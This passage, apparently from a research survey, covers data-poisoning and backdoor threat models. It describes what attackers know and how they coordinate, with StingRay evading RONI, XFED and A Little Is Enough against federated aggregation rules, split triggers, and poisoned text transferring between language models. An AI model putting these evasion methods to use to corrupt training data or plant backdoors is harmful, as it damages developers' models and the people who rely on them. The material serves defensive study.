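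If a developer trains a model from scratch, its final parameters don't exist yet when the attacker writes the poison. To predict them, the attacker would have to reproduce the training run exactly, which requires knowing the architecture, the algorithm, the data and even the random numbers.

For some attacks, the attacker needs to know both the server's aggregation rule and the honest clients' updates. In the earlier example, the four honest updates were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. Suppose the server discards any update more than 0.3 from the median and averages the rest. If a hostile client sends 0.7, the median is 1.0, so the server accepts the update and the average falls to 0.98. If the client sends 0.6, the server discards it and the average stays at 1.05. The attacker needs both the rule and the honest updates to work out that 0.7 is the lowest value the server will accept.

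### Surrogate models

An attacker who can't see the victim's model can train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, on whatever data and features are available. The attacker designs poison that works on the surrogate and hopes it will also work on the victim's model. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Researchers can measure how much a piece of knowledge helps the attacker by building the surrogate without it and counting how many attacks still transfer.

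An attacker with a poor surrogate makes weaker poison and can misjudge whether the attack is ready. Suciu and colleagues therefore recorded three success rates when they tested poisoning under the FAIL scheme. Perceived success is the share of attacks that worked on the surrogate. Actual success is the share that worked on both the surrogate and the victim. Potential success is the share that would work on the victim if the attacker launched every attack, including those that failed on the surrogate.

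Duddu and colleagues list four things that improve the transfer of attacks on already trained models: attacker data that overlaps with the training set, attacker data from a similar distribution, a surrogate that behaves like the victim, and a surrogate that shares the victim's architecture. These plausibly help a poisoner too, and the FAIL experiments tested several of them.

### The StingRay experiments

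StingRay, the attack that Suciu and colleagues designed for these tests, makes a model misclassify one chosen input, called the target. The attacker can't set labels. To get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, the attacker works as follows:

1. Pick a harmless app that resembles the malicious one.
2. Copy a few of the malicious app's features into it, such as permissions it requests, while keeping it harmless enough that antivirus engines will label it so.
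3. Discard the altered app if training on it would noticeably worsen the surrogate's other answers.
4. Repeat until the surrogate misclassifies the target or the budget runs out.

An attacker doesn't need to know exactly how antivirus engines work to get poisoned apps labelled harmless. Suciu and colleagues built thousands of poisoned apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of those made from apps that VirusTotal still considered harmless, 89% kept the harmless label.

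They attacked four systems, at first with full knowledge of each:

| System | Type of model | What the attacker does | Average number of poisoned examples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Neural network | Adds altered images | 16 | 70% |
| Android malware detector | Linear classifier | Adds altered apps | 77 | 50% |
| Predictor of which software flaws hackers will exploit | Linear classifier | Posts tweets about flaws already in the training set | 7 | 6% |
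| Predictor of data breaches | Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | Gets organisations' computers onto blacklists | 18 | 34% |

The attacker had full knowledge in all four cases, so lack of knowledge can't explain the 6%. The likely reason is that the attacker can change only the features that come from Twitter. The effect of limited access is clearer in the breach predictor, whose 34% combines two scenarios. Success was 5% when the attacker could influence fewer features and 63% when it could influence more.

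Suciu and colleagues then took knowledge away, one dimension at a time, for the image classifier and the malware detector. They left out step 3 in these tests. To limit feature knowledge, they hid the outer part of each image, or all but 20% or 60% of the malware detector's features. To limit knowledge of the algorithm, they gave the attacker a smaller neural network, or a linear classifier with a different training method or settings. For limited data, the attacker had only part of the training set, or a set made up partly or wholly of similar examples. They also tested leverage, the share of features an attacker can change. These were the actual success rates:

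| What the attacker lacked | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% |
| Knowledge of some features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Part of the training set | 68% | 27% |
| The real training set, with similar data in its place | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| The ability to change some features | 70–78% | 32% |

Keeping features secret hindered the malware attack far more than anything else. When the attacker knew only a fifth of the features, 79% of attacks appeared to work when tested on the attacker's surrogate model, but only 3% actually did. The attacker would therefore release the poison without knowing that it had failed.

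Suciu and colleagues conclude that feature secrecy and limited leverage mattered most for this detector. The evidence for leverage is weaker, because the limited-leverage attackers with reported success rates of 12% and 16% also had only a small part of the training set. When attackers had the whole training set, limited leverage reduced success from 50% to 32%, about as much as not knowing the exact algorithm did.

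Limiting the attacker's knowledge made little difference for the image classifier. The experiment used only 100 targets, so chance alone could move each success rate by about five points. Even the attacker with full knowledge perceived a 78% success rate but achieved 70%, because the training software didn't process examples in the same order each time.

### What has changed since 2018

These experiments used small models, and later attacks have often needed to know less about the victim. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) tested an image backdoor using surrogate models with three architectures and two training algorithms. The backdoor transferred even when the surrogate's configuration was completely different from the victim's.

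*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned text that one language model writes and another trains on. The attack worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which one trained on it. It also survived 11 defences that operate on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. A defender who knew exactly how the attacker had placed the poison still couldn't filter it out.

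Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor didn't depend on the victim's model either. But an attacker who knows nothing about the model may be unable to predict how well an attack will work. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the same poison worked far better on larger models.

Feature secrecy was the strongest protection in the malware tests, because a malware detector can rely on measurements that outsiders don't know about. It is hard to apply to language models, whose input is text that anyone can write.

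### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers use "adaptive" for three kinds of attacker. Imagine a spam filter whose owner removes oddly worded emails before training. A defence-aware attacker knows about this step and writes poisoned emails with normal wording. A feedback-adaptive attacker sends some emails, looks at how the filter responds and changes the next batch. A sample-adaptive attacker reads the emails in the training set before deciding how to corrupt it.

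An attacker can be any one of these without being the others. For example, an attacker who learns by trial and error may never find out what the defence is. One who buys expired domains from a published list of image addresses is sample-adaptive, because they can inspect the dataset first, but may know nothing about the developer's filters.

Statisticians and security researchers can give the same attacker opposite labels. Statisticians call an attacker "oblivious" if it hasn't seen the sample. Canonne and colleagues let their oblivious attacker know the algorithm and the distribution the data come from, as do Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*. A security researcher would call that attacker "adaptive" because it knows the defence.

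*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes its own sense of "adaptive", which is sample-adaptive, from the sense used in research on online algorithms. In that research, an adaptive attacker is feedback-adaptive, meaning that it changes the input in response to what the algorithm has already done. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker who could practise against a data screen got harmful training data past it, given enough attempts.

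### Why security researchers assume a defence-aware attacker

Security researchers normally judge a defence against an attacker who knows about it, mainly because the developer chooses the defence first and may keep it for years, so attackers can study it before they act. Many defences come from published papers and open-source code, and former employees know about others. If a defence works only while it is secret, one leak can defeat it without the developer noticing.

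A defence called RONI (Reject on Negative Impact) discards a training example if adding it noticeably lowers the model's accuracy. This can stop crude attacks that were designed without RONI in mind, but step 3 of StingRay removes the examples RONI would reject before the defender sees them. Suciu and colleagues ran RONI against 97 successful attacks on the malware detector, and it caught none of the poison.

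Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) assume strong white-box attackers in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* because they are testing a defence. Theorists also often define robustness so that the defender chooses a method before the attacker chooses a strategy. In Lechner and colleagues' definition of robust learning, the learner has to choose one method that works against every permitted attacker, so the attacker can adapt its strategy to that method.

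Assuming a well-informed attacker makes sense for testing a defence but can exaggerate the danger from real attackers. Suciu and colleagues make this objection to research that assumes attackers have complete knowledge of proprietary systems. Even a defence-aware attacker may not know everything about the defence. A developer can publish a randomised method and keep its random choices secret, much as a cipher can be public while its key is not.

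### Does it help to see the training set?

An attacker who has seen the training set can sometimes do far more damage than one who hasn't. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) tested both on a simple classification task. The attacker who saw the data raised the classifier's error in proportion to the poison budget. Three strategies that didn't use the data had no consistent effect, though a better data-oblivious strategy might exist.

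Blanc and colleagues asked whether a learner could change its algorithm to remove the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the data. They give an example in which this advantage is extreme. The data are 10,000 fair coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s, and the algorithm answers "yes" if the number of 1s is a multiple of 100. The attacker can change 1% of the tosses. An attacker who sees 5,037 ones can turn 37 of them into zeros and force a "yes". An attacker who hasn't seen the tosses can only make the coin slightly unfair, and the chance of a "yes" stays close to 1%.

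The learner can fix this by collecting a million tosses, letting the attacker corrupt those, and running the algorithm on a random 10,000 of them. The attacker can still set the total number of 1s in the whole million. But the number of 1s in the random subsample typically varies by about 50 in either direction, so the attacker can't control whether it is a multiple of 100.

Blanc and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that subsampling would always work, and proved it for attackers who only add examples. Blanc and Valiant proved it for every kind of corruption that fits their cost framework, in a paper that they first posted in 2024 and revised in October 2026. Take any algorithm that uses $n$ examples, and choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The learner collects

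$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

examples, the sample-adaptive attacker corrupts them, and the learner runs the algorithm on $n$ of them chosen at random. For any yes-or-no test of the output, the highest chance of a "yes" that this attacker can achieve is within $\varepsilon$ of what a sample-oblivious attacker could achieve against the original algorithm. The oblivious attacker has the same budget and can make the same kinds of change, but has to choose a corrupted distribution before anyone draws the sample.

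The number $d$ is how many values the attacker could give to a single example, including its original value. An attacker who only deletes examples has $d = 2$, since each example is either kept or deleted. So does an attacker who only flips labels between "spam" and "not spam". If an attacker can replace an example with anything, $d$ is the number of possible examples, but only its logarithm appears in the formula.

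### The idea of the proof

Half of the proof shows that seeing the sample never puts an attacker at a disadvantage. A sample-adaptive attacker can imitate an oblivious one by making the same changes at random. These changes stay within the budget on average but may exceed it for a particular sample, and then the attacker has to undo some. Blanc and Valiant show that it undoes at most $5\sqrt{m}$ changes on average. If $m$ is much larger than $n^2$, a random subsample of $n$ examples probably contains none of the examples whose changes were undone.

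The harder half shows that the oblivious attacker can do almost as well. Suppose again that the data are fair coin tosses and the attacker can change half of them. An attacker who sees the sample can set every toss to the more common value. A random pair of tosses is then (0, 0) or (1, 1), each with probability one half. No single oblivious attack produces this, because the learner draws each toss independently, and any coin that can give both 0s and 1s sometimes gives a mixed pair.

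An oblivious attacker can get the same result by tossing its own coin and then making the data all 0s or all 1s. It doesn't need the coin, because the success rate of the random choice is the average of the two fixed attacks' success rates. At least one fixed attack does at least as well as that average, and the attacker can use that one.

Blanc and Valiant prove that every sample-adaptive attack, after subsampling, looks almost like a random choice among oblivious attacks. To find these oblivious attacks, they fix the values of $k$ random examples in the corrupted sample. In the coin case, fixing one example determines the rest. More generally, the pinning lemma implies that once enough examples are fixed, a small random group of the others is nearly independent, as an oblivious attack requires. Each set of values for the $k$ examples then gives one oblivious attack.

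Fixing too many examples causes a different problem. If someone fixed all $m$, the result would be one particular list of values, and an oblivious attacker might not have the budget to turn the original distribution into that list. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the total error is

$$n\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{k}} + n\sqrt{\frac{k \ln d}{m}}$$

The left-hand term comes from examples that are still linked, and the right-hand term from going over budget. Setting $k = n^2 \ln d / \varepsilon^2$ makes the left-hand term equal to $\varepsilon$. The right-hand term then also equals $\varepsilon$ if $m = n^4 (\ln d)^2 / \varepsilon^4$, which gives the theorem's sample size.

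Theorists can use the theorem to extend a guarantee against the easier attacker to the harder one. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) does this for classifiers with a straight boundary between two classes. It proves a guarantee against an oblivious attacker, then applies the theorem to cover an attacker who sees the sample and can replace any example within the budget.

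### What the equivalence costs

For an algorithm that uses 100 examples, with $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires about 480 billion examples even if the formula's hidden constant is only 1. The proof requires a sample this large, but a smaller one may be enough in practice. Three results show that some increase is unavoidable.

Canonne and colleagues studied Gaussian mean testing, in which the learner receives noisy points in many dimensions and must decide whether their true centre is at the origin or at least a certain distance away. For suitable settings, $n$ samples are enough against an oblivious attacker, but about $n^{4/3}$ are needed against a sample-adaptive one, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $n$ is 1,000, the sample-adaptive case requires about 10,000 samples.

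The sample-adaptive attacker has an advantage here because random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. An attacker who hasn't seen the honest points can't guess the direction of their sum, while one who has seen them can add points that cancel or exaggerate it. The gap remains even if the attacker can only add points. However, Canonne and colleagues found strong evidence that it disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time, because those seem to need the larger number of samples against either attacker. The gap is also absent when the task is to estimate the centre rather than test it.

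Blanc and Valiant give a simpler example with a larger gap. A learner sees numbers drawn uniformly at random from an unknown set and estimates the set's size from how often numbers repeat. With 2,000 draws, the learner expects about two matching pairs if the set has a million numbers and about 200 if it has 10,000. A sample-adaptive attacker who can delete half the draws after seeing them can remove all the repeats, so that both samples look the same. An oblivious attacker can only stop some numbers from appearing, so the learner can still estimate the set's size roughly from repeats among the others. If the set may contain up to $M$ numbers, the learner needs about $\sqrt{M}$ draws against the oblivious attacker and about $M$ against the sample-adaptive one.

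In the third result, Lechner and colleagues constructed a family of distributions over infinitely many values. A learner can estimate any of them from a finite sample even if an oblivious attacker adds examples, but no amount of data is enough if the attacker is sample-adaptive. This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, because $\ln d$ is infinite when an attacker can add any of infinitely many values.

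Lechner and colleagues describe their problem as "somewhat contrived". Computers also store numbers with finite precision, so $d$ is finite. If an algorithm reads $b$ bits for each of $p$ measurements, an example has $2^{bp}$ possible values, so $\ln d$ is at most about $0.7bp$.

### Is it worth keeping a dataset secret?

Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding the training data from the attacker adds little robustness, whereas Canonne and colleagues had suggested that secrecy might be a partial defence against poisoning. I think this depends on whether the developer can get more data. A developer who can collect far more examples than the algorithm needs can publish them all and train on a random subsample. A hospital with 1,000 patient records can't do that without leaving most of them out of training, so hiding the records may be worthwhile.

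The theorem also covers only the secrecy of the sample. Its oblivious attacker doesn't know which examples are in the sample, but does know the algorithm and the distribution of the data. The theorem doesn't cover hiding the features a model uses, which reduced the malware attack's success rate from 50% to as little as 3% in the StingRay experiments.

Neither kind of secrecy would have stopped Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, because an attacker could write the poisoned documents without seeing anything else in the training set.

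## How much does coordination among attackers add?

An attacker who controls several participants can combine what each of them knows and coordinate their actions. In federated learning, combining this knowledge can partly make up for not seeing the honest clients' updates. Coordination can also make the hostile updates look alike, which a server may notice.

### Forms of coordination

Hostile participants can share anything from nothing at all to every detail of an attack:

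| Arrangement | Example | What the participants share |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, one participant | Someone breaks into a single phone | Nothing |
| Independent attackers | Two companies each try to bias a model towards their own products | Nothing, and their goals may conflict |
| One attacker directing many participants | Someone runs 1,000 hacked phones from a control server | A goal and a plan, plus data and updates in every round |
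| Malware with no control server | The same program runs on 1,000 phones that never contact one another | A goal and a plan, fixed in advance |
| Fake participants (Sybils) | One computer poses as 1,000 phones | Everything, because one operator runs them all |
| Attackers who trade | A poisoner helps someone else extract private data from the finished model | Results, but not goals |

More hostile participants can do more damage even if they hardly coordinate. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. They added Sybils that held 1s labelled as 7s. One Sybil made the model misclassify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. Only one honest client had correctly labelled 1s, so two Sybils could outweigh it. The increase came from the number of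 Sybils, since both just trained on the same kind of false data. To measure what coordination adds, researchers have to keep the number of hostile clients fixed and change only what they share.

### Pooled estimates and a common direction

To find the most harmful update that a robust rule will accept, a hostile client needs good estimates of the average honest update and of how much honest updates vary. It can compute one honest update from its own data, but that update may be far from the average, and the client can't estimate the variation from a single update.

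Clients that pool their honest updates get a better estimate. If updates typically differ from the average by $\sigma$ (the standard deviation), the average of $n$ of them has a typical error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Pooling data from four compromised clients halves the error in the attackers' estimate of the average, compared with using one client, and pooling data from 100 cuts it to a tenth. This assumes that the compromised clients' data resemble everyone else's. If all the hacked phones belong to speakers of one language, pooling gives a precise estimate of the average for those speakers, which differs from the average for all clients.

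*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) presents an attack based on this idea. Attackers in earlier work could generally see every participant's data. Here the corrupt workers see only their own data and use it to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each of the model's weights. They then all send the same value, $\mu + z\sigma$, for each weight.

The attackers choose the largest $z$ that still lets them control the median. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are corrupt. They need two honest workers to send higher values than theirs, so that 26 of the 50 values are at or above theirs. Two out of 50 is 4%, and in a bell curve about 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so $z$ is 1.75.

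Against some aggregation rules, extra corrupt workers help the attacker mainly by providing information. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, picks the one update closest to its neighbours and discards the rest, so only one corrupt worker has to send the false update. The others help estimate what an honest update looks like. When 20% of workers were corrupt and shifted every weight by one standard deviation, an image classifier lost 66% of its normal accuracy with Krum and 28% with plain averaging.

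Plain averaging did better because the honest updates diluted the small shift. But Baruch and colleagues suggest that a coordinated group can prepare for this by having one worker send an enormous value in case the server uses plain averaging, while the others carry out the subtle attack in case it doesn't.

A group also does more damage if its members all push the model the same way. If 100 clients each push it one unit in unrelated directions, most of the effect cancels and the total is about 10 units, compared with 100 if they agree on a direction. They can agree before training starts, so they don't need to stay in contact.

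### Splitting a backdoor

Attackers can also divide a backdoor among several clients. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) explains that in most federated backdoor attacks, every compromised client trains on the same trigger. In the Distributed Backdoor Attack (Xie et al., 2020), each client trains on only one piece of the trigger. For example, the full trigger might be four coloured rectangles near the corner of an image. Each of four clients adds one rectangle to its images and gives them the attacker's chosen label. To activate the backdoor once the model is in use, the attacker puts all four rectangles on an image.

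According to *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023), pieces of a trigger planted by different clients combine into a stronger trigger, whereas unrelated triggers planted at the same time don't reinforce one another. The clients only need the same trigger design and target label, which the attacker can give them in advance.

Researchers disagree about how much attackers gain by splitting a trigger across clients. *DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that split triggers succeed more often than a single trigger when a central server combines the updates. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) cites work showing that splitting weakens the attack, which then needs more poisoned examples, and that these become visible when the server combines the updates. Both could be true, because splitting can make each client look less suspicious but make the attack easier to detect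 across the group.

Liu and colleagues found that when clients exchange models directly, without a central server, success depended on the attackers' positions in the network. Their improved attack estimates the distance between each pair of attackers, groups them by distance and splits the trigger within each group. This takes more coordination than handing out a design in advance.

### How similar updates give attackers away

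Sybils with a common goal tend to push the model in the same direction round after round. Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, looks for this. The server adds up all the updates that client $i$ has sent so far, giving a total $H_i$, and compares the directions of these totals. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two totals that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Each client's influence starts from

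$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i}\cos(H_i, H_j)$$

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95, while no honest client has a similarity above 0.2 with any other client. FoolsGold gives each Sybil a weight of 0.05 and each honest client a weight of at least 0.8. It then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and exaggerates the differences between them, which in this example reduces the Sybils' influence to zero. A further step protects honest clients who happen to resemble a Sybil.

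FoolsGold works without an estimate of the number of Sybils, and having more of them makes the similarity among their updates easier to detect. In one test, it stopped 990 Sybils from overpowering ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, because no other client was sending similar updates. The server also has to see each client's update, so FoolsGold doesn't work with secure aggregation, a privacy technique that reveals only the combined result. Comparing every pair of clients also takes a lot of computing, since 1,000 clients make about 500,000 pairs. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes this problem and adapts the idea for networks without a server.

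Coordinated attackers can try to disguise the similarity of their updates. Suppose two Sybils both want to send (1, 0). If one sends (1, 3) and the other (1, −3), the total is still (2, 0), but the cosine similarity falls from 1 to −0.8. To counter this, Fung and colleagues compare only the weights that matter most to the model's answers. If the second weight is unimportant, the server ignores it and the two updates look identical again.

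Whether similar updates help or hurt attackers depends on the defence. Krum favours updates that have close neighbours, so hostile clients benefit from sending the same update. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum, a version that averages several updates, removed honest clients when their data differed widely and the Sybils' updates were more alike. FoolsGold instead gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar.

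### XFED: attackers who never communicate

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) asked whether hostile clients need to communicate. They call an attack non-collusive if compromised clients share no information with each other or a control server while preparing their updates. The clients can still run the same malware and have the same goal.

XFED aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. Each compromised client works alone:

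1. It trains honestly on its own data, which gives a set of weights $\phi$.
2. It looks at how much the shared model changed in recent rounds and uses this to choose a distance $\mu$.
3. It moves its weights that distance towards zero and sends the result to the server.

As a formula, the most effective version sends

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

Suppose the model has one weight, and its recent changes were 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The median change is 1.0, and the median distance from it is 0.1. XFED adds four times this distance to the median change, so $\mu$ is 1.4. A client whose honest weight is 5.0 sends 5.0 − 1.4 = 3.6.

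An attacker can use past versions of the shared model in place of the pooling that Baruch and colleagues used. Each change in the model summarises what the honest clients sent, and the server gives that information to every client it picks. A lone client can therefore estimate how large a change would look normal without coordinating with other attackers.

Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets, which covered images, customers' purchases and readings from phone sensors. They compared it with four colluding attacks, including *A Little Is Enough*, and two that use fake clients. The table gives the results for handwritten digits, with 20 of 100 clients hostile, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

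| Server's method | XFED | Best colluding attack | Best fake-client attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Clipped Clustering | 80.1 | 23.6 | 5.6 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 6.9 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 35.2 | 6.8 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 3.6 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
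| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.2 |

XFED did far more damage than the other attacks against several defences that filter out suspicious updates. Fang, a colluding attack, did more damage than XFED against plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean, but its attackers also knew which rule the server used. FLTrust, which checks updates against one computed from a small trusted dataset, limited the damage from every attack.

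The FoolsGold row fits the idea that coordination makes attackers easier to spot, but the gap was much smaller on some other datasets. Against FoolsGold in a test with handwritten letters and digits, XFED lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the best colluding attack lowered it by 9.3. That test simulated 50,000 clients, a setting in which real attackers would find it hard to coordinate. Against Multi-Krum in the same test, XFED lowered accuracy by 15.6 points and Fang lowered it by 22.6.

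These comparisons don't isolate the value of communication, because XFED also chooses the direction and size of its changes differently. Mouri and colleagues attribute its performance mainly to how it sets the size. When they replaced the multiplier of four with zero, the damage against SignGuard fell from 81.2 points to 23.5, slightly less than the best colluding attack caused. A better test would compare XFED as designed with a version whose clients pool their updates to choose $\mu$.

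Clients that can communicate could still run XFED without communicating, so the ability to communicate can't weaken their best attack unless setting up the connection exposes them. XFED shows that an attack can do serious damage without messages in every round, but its clients still follow a common plan from the malware's author.

### Is collusion unrealistic?

Mouri and colleagues argue that colluding attacks are impractical. Published attacks typically need about 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a system of a million. These devices need a control server to exchange updates. Firewalls may detect the traffic, phones join and leave unpredictably, and losing the control server can end the attack.

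These difficulties are real, but XFED removes only the need for attackers to communicate. The attacker still has to break into the devices. XFED got past several defences with 5% of clients, which is 500 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for a realistic attacker.

Mouri and colleagues also say that collusion is unrealistic when the clients are organisations such as hospitals, because breaching several secure networks is extremely difficult. It would be just as difficult for an attacker using XFED, and most of their experiments use this kind of system. Malware in a software update that all the hospitals install could avoid this difficulty, and XFED's independence from a control server would then be useful.

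The argument that communication makes coordination difficult doesn't apply to fake clients. One operator can run thousands of them on a few computers using phone emulators, so they can pool estimates or add noise that cancels out across clients without sending messages between hacked devices. Mouri and colleagues object that identity checks may expose fake clients. This casts doubt on whether the attacker can get them into the system, but once they are in, they can coordinate with almost no effort. A developer who lets anyone register should therefore assume that hostile clients can coordinate fully.

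Fake clients don't always need to coordinate much, either. In MPAF, one of the two fake-client attacks in the XFED tests, the operator picks an inaccurate model $w'$ in advance. If the current model is $w_t$, every fake client sends

$$\lambda(w' - w_t)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards $w'$. The server supplies $w_t$, so each client can calculate this alone. If real phones ran MPAF with $w'$ built into the malware, the attack would meet Mouri and colleagues' definition of non-collusive. Its poor results against most defences therefore say little about what fake clients could do if they used their ability to coordinate.

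Theorists often avoid the question by assuming full coordination. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) proves a guarantee for a network without a server in which one adversary controls every hostile node and knows all the honest updates. The adversary can also send different updates to different nodes in the same round. The guarantee still holds if the attackers never communicate, although a weaker defence might be enough against them.

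### Rivals and unreliable partners

Independent attackers can interfere with one another. Alipour and Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, studied "dictator" clients, which try to make the model learn only from their own data. In each round, a dictator works out what everyone else contributed in the previous round and sends an update that cancels it. The main experiments had five clients, each with images from two classes, and a server that combined all the updates without a robust aggregation rule.

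The attack succeeded when only one client was a dictator. On handwritten digits, the model scored between 94% and 99.6% on the dictator's two digits, depending on which client it was, and zero on everyone else's. When all five clients tried this independently, they ruined the model for everyone. Each client's first contribution was added to the model once and then cancelled by each of the other four clients, which moved the model a net three steps in the wrong direction.

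Cooperating dictators avoid this by dividing the cancellation between them, so two partners each cancel half of what the honest clients contributed. When the clients with digits 2 to 5 cooperated this way, the model scored about 88% on each partner's digits and zero on the other digits. The partners have to know how many of them there are, or they will cancel too much or too little.

Attackers who cooperate may still have different goals. Alipour and Amiri show that one dictator can secretly keep track of the model it would have trained alone, cooperate for a while, and then send an update that steers the shared model to that one. A threat model that assumes full cooperation can therefore overstate what separate attackers would achieve together. Sybils don't have this conflict because a single attacker controls them all.

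### Attackers who trade results

Attackers with different goals can also help each other at different stages. Duddu and colleagues compare this to cybercrime markets, where one criminal sells stolen data to another. In what they call train-test collusion, one attacker poisons the training data to make the finished model easier for another to attack. For example, poisoning can increase the difference between the model's behaviour on records it was trained on and its behaviour on new ones. This makes it easier for the second attacker to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

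Duddu and colleagues predict which attackers could help each other by looking for factors that one attack changes and another depends on. Poisoning can add rare kinds of examples, which models tend to memorise, and this helps an attacker who wants to identify training records. The same poisoning should hinder model extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy on the original model's answers, because the copy may learn the rare cases badly.

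They tested this prediction by putting backdoors in image classifiers and then copying the classifiers. Poisoning did not improve the copies. With 25,000 queries, the copy of a 100-class classifier gave the same answer as the original on 66.6% of test images without poisoning, and on 40.1% at the lowest poison rate. For a ten-class classifier, agreement fell from 89.6% to 84.4%, but it did not fall when only 2,500 queries were used.

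The experiment is weak evidence about poisoners who deliberately try to help, because it used ordinary backdoors. The poison also damaged the original models. The 100-class model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 33.7%, which may itself have made its answers harder to copy. The paper is inconsistent about the amount of poison, giving 0.05% to 0.2% in the description and 5% to 20% in the results.

In Duddu and colleagues' other four experiments, both attackers targeted a finished model, and sharing results helped in all four. In one, an attacker tried to tell whether one sex made up 45% or 55% of the people in a set of training photographs. Using a partner's copies of the model raised the attacker's accuracy from 70% to at least 98%. In the other three, one attacker reconstructed training images and passed them to a partner. The images improved the partner's guesses about individuals and about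 the dataset as a whole, but they helped less with identifying training records when they made up three quarters of the partner's data.

How much a partner adds depends on what the attacker already knows. For example, an attacker who can read the model's weights doesn't need a partner to supply a copy of the model, and one who has the whole training set doesn't need reconstructed images.

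## When and how often can the attacker act?

Training usually continues after an attack, and later steps on clean data can undo some of the damage. An attack late in training may therefore leave more damage in the finished model than the same attack early on.

### One-off and repeated attacks

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) distinguishes one-shot attacks, which take place in a single round, from attacks that continue through some or all of training. In a simple example, a model has one weight, which starts at its correct value. In each round, honest training moves the weight a tenth of the way back to that value, and then the attacker may push it away. The attacker can push it by a total of 4 over ten rounds.

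| When the attacker pushes | Distance from the correct value after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| By 4 in the first round | 1.5 |
| By 0.4 in every round | 2.6 |
| By 4 in the last round | 4.0 |

The late push does the most damage if training stops there. Another 20 rounds of honest training would shrink it to about 0.5. An attacker who keeps pushing by 0.4 can eventually hold the weight almost 4 away from its correct value.

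The survey also cites experiments in which backdoors tended to last longer when attackers planted them after the federated model had converged, because the model then changes little from round to round. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, point out that replacing the whole model in one round also works best at this stage, because the other clients' updates are small.

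Something similar happens when a developer retrains a finished model on new data. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned examples had larger gradients, relative to clean ones, when a model was retrained than when it was trained from scratch, because the retrained model already fitted the clean data.

An attacker who acts only once can still affect many rounds. If someone plants false data on a phone before training starts, the phone may train on that data every time the server selects it. Revising the data during training is harder because the attacker needs information as well as access. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider repeated data poisoning impractical in federated learning when the attacker can't see the current model, because the attacker then has nothing to adapt the data to.

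### Time as a budget

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose limiting the attacker's time instead of the number of poisoned examples. Someone who posts on the web can always post more, but can't post in the past. If $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the earliest and latest examples that the attacker inserts or removes, and $t_{\text{end}}$ is when data collection ends, then

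$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1$$

If a developer collects data until December and an attacker poisons it from August to October, the attack has an earliness of five months and a duration of three. A guarantee against attacks of this duration can hold no matter how many examples the attacker poisons.

Wang and Feizi assume that attackers can't set the dates directly. This assumption fails if the developer dates an image by when its web address first appeared in a list, because someone who buys a lapsed domain can put a new image at an old address. Using the download date avoids this problem but gives all the images in a single crawl nearly the same date.

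### Who has access at each stage?

Developers train language models in stages that use different data, so access to one stage doesn't imply access to another:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, mostly from the web | Anyone who can publish a page |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good answers | Contractors and publishers of datasets |
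| Preference training | Pairs of answers, with the better one marked | People who rate answers, and publishers of datasets |
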